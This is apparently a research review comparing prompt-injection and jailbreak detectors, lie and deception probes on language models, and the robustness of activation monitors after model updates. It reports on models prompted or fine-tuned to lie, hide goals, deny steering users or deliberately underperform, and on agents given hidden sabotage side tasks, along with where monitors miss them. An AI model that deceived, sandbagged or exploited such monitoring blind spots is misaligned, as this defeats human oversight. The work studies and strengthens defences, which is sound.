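MTK's reference prompts partly determine which attack families it misses. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious reference prompts with examples resembling SAA, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones changed almost nothing. This is direct evidence that resemblance to a detector's own examples can determine what it catches, but the effect did not hold on Mistral, where the SAA-like examples reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

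The choice between F1 and detection at a fixed false-positive rate can also change the ranking. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors on injections mixed with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. TF-IDF had a higher macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, than DeBERTa (0.81 against 0.73). At 1% false positives, DeBERTa caught more injections (35% against 23%), but this difference is uncertain because the standard deviations over three training splits were 19 and 9 points. The ranking changed more clearly with the dataset. On a broader set of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, DeBERTa had the higher macro-F1 (0.75 against 0.50).

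Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf tool that uses ProtectAI v2. On the prompts with suspicious words, it caught no injections at a 1% false-positive rate. On a standard injection benchmark, it caught more at the same rate than the two leading models they had trained. Liu's 0.5% for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo is therefore typical of some test sets but much too low for others.

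### When the threshold comes from other data

Most of these comparisons set a new threshold for each test, whereas a deployed detector keeps the threshold its developer chose. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts typed directly to a model, then applied the same threshold to emails and tables from BIPIA. The table shows the results for injections that redirect the model without containing harmful content.

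| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 19.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 30.7% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 3.3% | 2.7% | 0.585 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.7% | 39.7% | 0.424 |

The Qwen judge separates injected documents from harmless ones well, but its fixed threshold is too strict for these documents and needs to be changed. At that threshold it catches fewer injections than ProtectAI v2, so it ranks lower when only caught injections count. ProtectAI v2 does worse than random guessing because it flags a larger share of harmless documents than of injected ones, and no single cutoff on its scores would make it a good detector here.

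The fixed thresholds also obscure a change in ranking. ProtectAI v2 has a higher AUROC than the smaller Prompt Guard 2 on the direct prompts (0.882 against 0.777) but a lower one on the injected documents. It still catches a larger share of the attacks in the documents, as it does with the direct prompts, because its threshold allows far more false alarms on the documents.

Jailbreak detectors can also have a different false-positive rate in use than intended when their thresholds are set on curated prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on Dolly, a set of instructions written for training language models. On prompts from real users, MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On Mistral, GradSafe's rate was 30.4% and HiddenDetect's was 2.6%. Comparing how many attacks the two catch at these nominally equal thresholds would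 greatly favor GradSafe. Updating the monitored model can similarly change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

False alarms matter just as much when a detector is compared with the model's own behavior. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 internal monitors with the refusals of 15 models. One monitor, Latent Guard, checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, every internal monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, which leaves almost no room to rank them.

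Mishra and colleagues then used reworded prompts, including harmless requests that sound alarming and harmful ones that sound legitimate. On the jailbreak-style prompts in this set, Latent Guard caught about 62% of the harmful ones at its published threshold, but it also flagged about 45% of the harmless ones. A monitor can appear to beat a model's refusals just by flagging more prompts, so the researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. At that rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of all the harmful reworded prompts, compared with 32% for refusals.

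That result applies when Latent Guard reads the activations at the end of the user's request. When it reads them just before the reply begins, it catches 44%, more than the refusals do. But by then the activations largely reflect whether the model will refuse, so this version offers little independent protection when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. Part of its lead comes from the labelling rule, which counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that the rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

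Even with matched false alarms, the result depends on which harmless prompts set the limit. Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and compared it with refusals under three threshold rules:

| Harmless prompts used to match false alarms | Harmful prompts caught by the probe, relative to refusals |
|---|---|
| Alarming-sounding requests | 47 points more |
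| Requests in the style of jailbreaks | 8 points fewer |
| Both kinds together | 2 points fewer |

Some models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The probe learned to give such requests low scores because its training data included many like them. A threshold set using only these prompts can therefore be low enough to catch many more harmful ones. At that threshold, however, the probe flags 59% of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, while the models refuse about 4% of them.

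The ranking also depends on the kind of harmful prompt. Refusals catch only 4.7% of harmful requests that come with a persuasive justification, and most of the internal monitors catch more. Refusals catch 64.8% of harmful requests reworded only in surface features such as spelling or dialect, and most monitors that read the end of the request catch fewer.

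## Lie and deception probes across models, prompts and datasets

Most studies of lie detection define a lie as a statement that the language model believes to be false. Researchers often can't tell from the text alone whether a model is lying, because the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. They therefore train probes on the model's activations, hoping to find a pattern that accompanies lying. The pattern a probe responds to depends on its training examples and on the prompt around the text it scores.

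### How a lie probe is built

Training a probe starts with pairs of examples that differ in honesty. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied a common method to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One system prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers then inserted the same statement as the model's reply under both prompts, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". Because the replies were identical, any difference in the activations came from the prompts. They ignored the last five tokens, which often reveal whether the statement is true.

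Each layer of the model produces a vector of activations, h, at every token. The researchers pick a layer and use logistic regression to find weights w and a constant b such that the score

s = w·h + b

is high under the deceptive prompt and low under the honest one. To score a new reply, they average h over its tokens and apply the formula once. Averaging the scores of the individual tokens would give the same number.

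A probe's threshold has to be set on the same kind of score that the probe uses to judge replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code for a well-known probe set its threshold on single-token scores, although the probe judged whole replies by their average token score. Correcting this lowered the probe's detection rate on a role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

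Prompts affect a probe at several points. The pair of training prompts determines which contrast the probe learns, and the monitored model's system prompt changes the activations the probe reads. Some methods add a follow-up question after the reply, such as "Did you lie?", and read the activations at the yes or no answer. The chat template also changes the text the model processes, because it wraps each turn in markers and may delete the model's earlier reasoning.

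### Training prompts and training facts

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompt pairs, sets of facts, layers and choices of token. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%, the layer 5.8% and the facts 4.5%.

These shares depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. The prompts covered many wordings and kinds of deception, while nearly all the training sets were lists of short factual statements. The result shows that swapping one such list for another matters little, but a different kind of training data could matter more.

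The researchers then tested probes on ten deception datasets, in which models lie under pressure, follow instructions to deceive or deliberately underperform on tests. The standard prompt pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset from 16 that target different kinds of deception raised the mean to 0.797.

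A prompt pair about giving convenient answers did best on one set of lies told under pressure, raising AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On deliberate underperformance, a pair about concealment did best, with 0.657 against 0.518. The choice of pair hardly mattered on a dataset where the model tries to convince a user of a false claim, because the standard probe already scored 0.984.

The 0.797 is too optimistic because the researchers chose each winning probe on the same data they used to test it. They also split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 probes on the other. The chosen probe came first in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance, so part of the advantage is real. A developer would still have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect. On artificial datasets each built around one kind of deception, the matching probe beat the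 standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only eight.

Training on more varied prompts can make a probe more accurate on one model and less accurate on another. Cooney and colleagues retrained a standard probe on these prompts and tested both versions on 32 models. The original probe was more accurate on 19 models and the retrained probe on ten, with three ties. On Qwen3.5 27B, retraining lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.82, but on Qwen3.6 27B, a later release of the same size, it raised accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92.

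### Four detectors on 32 models

Cooney and colleagues' main comparison uses trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers then gave the model one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying. They compared four detectors:

- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the reasoning and the reply but not the system prompt.
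- The Apollo probe, named after the research organization that developed it, follows the recipe described above.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the reply. It uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of activations.

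The table gives balanced accuracy for eight of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged.

| Monitored model | Judge | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
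| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The judge leads on 27 of the 32 models and ties for first on another. It comes last on the other four, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. Those four don't write out their reasoning before answering, so the judge sees only a wrong answer and has little evidence of whether the model knew the answer was wrong.

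All four detectors tend to do better on more capable models, but capability doesn't explain the judge's change of rank. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same score on the capability index that Cooney and colleagues used, yet the judge ranks first on one and last on the other.

The ranking of the two probes doesn't follow model capability either. Apollo beats Did-You-Lie on 22 models, ties on two and loses on eight, and those eight range from one of the weakest models to one of the strongest.

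The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen models to hide something, producing 13 trained liars. Some, for example, assume that the user is a woman and phrase their answers accordingly, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. These are the median results for the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning:

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
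|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo is more accurate than Did-You-Lie on prompted lies but less accurate on trained liars. Their AUROCs on the trained liars are equal, so Apollo's lower accuracy there comes from its threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary conversations. The unrelated-questions classifier has a more serious problem, because its AUROC falls from the highest of the three on prompted lies to the lowest on trained liars.

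The judge reached an accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. Part of its lead comes from how the researchers verified that the models held the hidden beliefs. They discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, which favors a detector that reads the reasoning.

The ranking of Apollo and Did-You-Lie can also reverse without fine-tuning. On the ordinary Qwen3.5 27B, Apollo was slightly more accurate on the trivia lies (0.95 against 0.93). When a system prompt instructed the same model to hide the user's gender, Apollo's accuracy fell to 0.50 and Did-You-Lie's to 0.85. A new threshold would not restore the original order, because Apollo's AUROC was 0.68 and Did-You-Lie's was at least 0.90.

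### The follow-up question and the chat template

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used follow-up questions to monitor AI agents. They told half of the agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, to carry out a hidden side task as well as the user's request. After every tool call, they added a question and inserted the answer "No." in one copy and "Yes." in another. The detector's score is the probe's output for "No." minus its output for "Yes.", which cancels anything that raises both equally.

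Researchers tried three questions on nine models. One asked about actions "misaligned to the user's intent", another about anything the user had not requested, and the third about a hidden side task. On Qwen3.5 2B, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33. On Qwen3.5 models with 9B or more parameters, it changed AUROC by at most 0.06.

Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models also became less sensitive with size, but more slowly. The largest difference was 0.16 on Nano (30 billion parameters) and 0.12 on Super (120 billion). Sensitivity also depended on the kind of probe. On BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, asking about a hidden side task raised the AUROC of linear probes on the very large Kimi K3 by up to 0.12, while more complex probes that combine many tokens scored between 0.97 and 0.99 with every question.

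The side-task question usually worked best, but it refers directly to what the researchers had planted. A developer who doesn't know what an agent might be hiding may not have such a well-matched question.

Cooney and colleagues found that the problem persists in a large model. They trained a separate version of the Did-You-Lie probe on each of three questions, and the median accuracies were close, at 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. On DeepSeek-V3.2, however, replacing "did you lie" with "were you being honest" lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.73. The Apollo probe scored 0.85 on that model, so which of the two probes scored higher depended on the wording. The separate training runs may account for part of the difference between versions.

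How the chat template treats earlier reasoning can matter as much as the question. Nemotron-3's template removes this reasoning by default. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept it, the probes' AUROCs on SHADE-Arena fell by 0.13 to 0.17 on Nano but changed by less than 0.02 on Ultra, the largest version. In another test, where hints pushed the model away from answers it would otherwise give consistently, keeping the reasoning improved every probe on all three Nemotron models, so neither setting is always better.

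### What a probe can detect instead of lying

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show why a lie probe can fail so completely. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the correct bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either one.

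With a rival, the two are always opposite. A probe that detects the required answer then ranks every case the wrong way round when researchers score it as a truth probe. On these cases,

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A last-layer probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't mean that the model had stopped representing the truth.

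The second probe had about twice as many examples and needed labelled lies, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. Detecting a lie about something the model has to work out is harder.

Accuracy on honest conversations doesn't show whether a probe will work on deceptive ones. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each. The AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under a 15th instruction and reused for all 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one of the 14 instructions, the new probe and the reused one both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but their AUROCs on rivals were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

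Role-play creates a similar ambiguity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked three models factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this first test, every false answer comes with a character prompt and every true answer with the assistant prompt, so a probe can get a perfect score by recognizing the prompt.

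The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. These are the AUROCs for five of the ten probes they compared:

| Probe | Llama 3.3 70B, separate prompts | Llama 3.3 70B, same prompt | Gemma 4 31B, separate prompts | Gemma 4 31B, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.905 | 0.955 |
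| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.940 | 0.838 |
| Apollo recipe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.915 | 0.607 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.171 |

On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie falls from first of the ten probes to last. Of the 45 pairs of probes, 21 change order on both Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 27B, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.07 for each model. On Llama, 13 pairs change order and tau is 0.42.

When the researchers put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, Did-You-Lie scored 0.991 on Llama, so pasting an answer into an unfamiliar context doesn't explain the drop.

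The result depends on what counts as a lie. The researchers label an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model playing a role might sincerely adopt the character's belief, in which case stating it would not be a lie. If the labels in the same-prompt test followed the character's beliefs instead, every label would switch, each AUROC would become 1 minus its current value, and the ranking of the probes would reverse.

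Other tests by von Klinski and colleagues have clearer labels. In one, the system prompt requires the answer in square brackets and the user asks for 7 + 6. The probe has to rate "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, as more honest than "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly rated the answer that followed instructions as more honest. The exception scored 0.956, but it scored only 0.196 on the persona test with separate prompts. The earlier probes were trained on examples in which honest answers also tended to follow instructions.

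A detector can also respond to the wording of the reply. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average activations when playing honest roles from its average activations when playing deceptive ones. They used the resulting direction to detect lies in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies from four models. It ranked lies better than probes trained on any single dataset on three of the models but failed on the fourth, Qwen.

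In one of the benchmark's datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Nearly all of Llama's lies there are denials, so checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest denials that used the same sentence. On Llama, none of the role-based directions did better than random directions could.

On the same dataset, the choice of layer can matter far more than it does in Natarajan and colleagues' averages. The benchmark's standard probe reads layer 20 of Llama and has an AUROC of 0.12. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranks the lies well, though it catches none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

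### Does broader training data solve the problem?

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that probes fail because their training data is too narrow. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In many of these conversations, an honest or deceptive reply is followed by a question about whether it was accurate, then an answer that is itself true or false. An honest admission can therefore follow a lie, so a probe can't succeed just by recognizing a deceptive conversation.

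Probes trained on this data did well at catching sabotage by agents. On Qwen3.5 397B, the best one had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a Kimi K3 monitor. On the three largest models, AUROC kept rising as the training set grew from 3,000 examples to about 153,000.

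Even with the broader data, it wasn't clear which probe to use. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four designs, and each caught more harmful steps than the other three on at least one of the nine models. A simple linear design did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra but had the lowest AUROC on Kimi K3, at 0.89, while the two most complex designs reached 0.98. If blocked requests count as alarms, one text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, caught more harmful steps on Kimi K3 than any of the probes.

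The new probes also did better on models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight such models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and report AUROCs of 0.90 or more on five. The AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails mathematics questions. These numbers can't be compared directly with the earlier median of 0.75, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's reasoning.

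This improvement may not come from the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested each model without a probe, by asking whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of their most complex probe.

A large training set doesn't by itself protect a probe from misleading cues. The DolusChat probe was trained on 129,776 responses, yet its AUROC on the bracket test with Llama was only 0.032. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues is trained on simple statements about three topics, plus questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer. Adding those questions to an earlier probe's training data raised its AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the bracket test and from 0.885 to 0.976 on the same-prompt persona test. Leaving out the one new topic made almost no difference.

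Those questions closely resemble the bracket test, so the perfect score there is unsurprising. The persona result is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no characters with false beliefs. Breaking the link between honesty and obedience seems to be what helps. FIBS combines variety with a similar attempt to separate honesty from other cues, so its results don't show how much each contributes. The persona tests did not include the FIBS probes.

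More training data may not fix the probe's failure on one of the models trained to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. It behaves normally for customers on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false positives, when the system prompt said that the user was a business customer, but flagged only 2% of the same denials when the prompt said that the user was on the free plan. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the hidden goal under the free-plan prompt, so the denial might not be a lie. Even so, a developer who tested the model only with that prompt would have missed the goal.

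## Probes left unchanged after a model update

A frozen probe is one whose weights stay the same after its model changes. Developers create one when they compress, fine-tune or replace a model without retraining its probe. The probe's AUROC may then fall. Even if it doesn't, the probe may flag far more harmless prompts or miss far more harmful ones at the old threshold.

### Why a probe fits only one checkpoint

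A linear probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), so the probe relies on those activations keeping the same meaning. Suppose a layer had only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the probe's score was 2h₁ − h₂. A prompt with activations (3, 1) scores 5. If an update moves them to (2, 2), the score falls to 2. If it moves them to (4, 3), a larger change, the score is still 5. A large change in the activations can therefore affect a probe less than a small one.

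Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer, so a probe trained on one will run on the other. But Bakker and Louizos found in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) that probes moved between the two did no better than chance.

Updates to a single model usually change less. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, and is meant to keep the outputs nearly the same. LoRA is meant to change the model's behavior. It trains a small set of extra weights that are added to the original ones, which stay fixed. QLoRA does the same with a quantized model. A new release can change all the weights, and sometimes the chat template too.

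Fine-tuning seems to reuse most of what a model already represents. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that a base model's features (concepts that researchers extract from its activations) remain relevant in its chat version, but that the chat version activates them in different patterns.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how far one such pattern moves. For four base models, Tsatsos took the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, then found the same direction in two successors of each model. It had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, and d is the distance between their means in standard deviations, then

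AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest geometry, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies d by cos θ. A rotation of 30 degrees would then lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.87.

The frozen probes did better than that on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. Their AUROCs changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score, like the move from (3, 1) to (4, 3). The size of the rotation also predicted poorly how much a probe's AUROC changed.

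### How much AUROC falls

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested many more updates. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks:

- The harmfulness probe looks for harmful requests.
- The privacy probe looks for personal information.
- The refusal probe uses XSTest to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a computer process.
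- The high-stakes probe separates high-stakes from low-stakes prompts that Duan wrote from templates.

Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five copies of each on different subsets of the data. With 12 updates, this would give 2,880 combinations of model, task, update, layer and copy, which Duan calls cells. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, so 2,520 cells remained.

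| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Cells that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization alone did little harm, but QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model, did the most. Merging permanently adds LoRA's extra weights to the original ones, which should not change the model's behavior. The matching results for the two LoRA rows suggest that the losses come from fine-tuning, not from how the developer runs the model. Many of the cells share a model and prompts, so 43% is the rate in this experiment, not the probability that a new LoRA update will damage a probe.

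The losses also depend on the task:

| Probe | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more | Median change in detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

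AUROC falls most for the privacy probe, but the detection rate at 1% false positives falls most for the high-stakes probe. The last column is noisy because each test has at most about 150 harmless prompts.

Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may be why the privacy probe did so badly. But training on refusals barely affected the refusal probe, so changing a behavior doesn't always degrade the probe for it.

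Other studies found quite different losses. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and Qwen2.5-7B, but their standard probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 on average after they fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA nine times and found a median loss of only 0.009. They picked the best layer for each probe, whereas the other two studies averaged over six fixed layers, which may explain part of the difference. In Shire and Kim's tests of public releases, AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers.

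### Mapping the new activations back to the old ones

A probe can lose accuracy after a model update even though the model still holds the information the probe needs. Duan retrained probes on the updated model's activations in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Retraining requires labelled prompts, so Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, called realignment. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map, A, that turns each new activation vector, h, into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then takes A·h as input instead of h.

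Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 111 had lost enough AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired all of them by a lenient criterion, which required a cell to regain half its lost AUROC or end above 0.70. But recovery was often nearly complete. The privacy probes, for example, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair depends on pairing old and new activations from the same prompt, because the map made the probes much worse when Duan paired activations from different prompts.

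### When AUROC holds but the threshold fails

Shire and Kim tested what happens to the false-positive rate when both the probe and its threshold stay the same. They used 16 updates between public checkpoints and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cells. Before each update, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Six of the cells show the range of results:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
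|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

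The first row is the case mentioned earlier, in which the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Its multiplier is 17.4 rather than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. Where the rate at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. After the update from v0.1 to v0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the false-positive rate fell and the probe caught half as many harmful prompts. A developer who checked only AUROC could not have told these two cases apart.

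Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine cells, most of which replace a base model with its chat version, and two came from the other nine, which mainly compare successive chat models. Shire and Kim don't conclude that updates to chat models are safer, because the two groups also differ in their prompts and input format.

As the earlier ten-prompt example showed, moving every score equally changes the error rates but not AUROC. Normal distributions show how large a move it takes. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at a threshold T is

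1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ).

Suppose the probe's scores start with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Add 1.3 | 15.2% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Multiply by 1.3 | 3.7% | 58% | 0.92 |
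| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |

A shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to produce a rate like the one Shire and Kim found for Mistral. The wider spread in the third row also pushes more of the harmless prompts over the threshold, although their average score doesn't change.

To check that real updates work this way, Shire and Kim gave the old scores of harmless prompts the mean and standard deviation of the new ones:

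adjusted score = μ_new + (old score − μ_old) × σ_new/σ_old.

They then compared the false-positive rate of the adjusted scores with the actual rate after the update. In the second group of updates, the adjusted scores reproduced the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, and in 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. For the 22 combinations in which the rate changed substantially, the figures were 77% and 41%. The method requires the scores from after the update, so it explains the change but can't forecast it.

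The type of fine-tuning data also affects the false-positive rate. After 100 steps of LoRA training, the rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target with general instruction data and 10.5 times with safety data. Each figure comes from a single training run. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful.

### Setting a new threshold

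A developer can correct the false-positive rate without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold. After the update, the developer runs them through the new model and picks the threshold that again flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine cells. The stored prompts have to resemble the harmless prompts the monitor will receive in use.

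The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the first Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold.

Realignment doesn't reliably fix the false-positive rate, so a developer who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold. Shire and Kim applied realignment to the 18 cells and their nine LoRA runs, keeping the old threshold. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. AUROC had hardly fallen in these cases, so there was little lost AUROC to recover.

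### When unequal losses reverse an order

Duan and Shire and Kim compare each probe with itself before and after an update. They don't rank rival detectors for the same task, so their results don't show whether an update changes which detector is best. Their figures do show when it could. If detector A leads detector B by g, and A then loses a while B loses b, the order reverses when

a − b > g.

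b is zero for a classifier that reads only the prompt. It gives a prompt the same score whichever model will answer it, and the label stays the same as long as it describes the prompt and not the model's behavior. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and a prompt classifier has 0.93. The probe would still lead at 0.944 after a loss of 0.006, Duan's largest median loss from quantization, but would fall behind at 0.893 after a loss of 0.057, the median for QLoRA. Realignment might then restore its lead.

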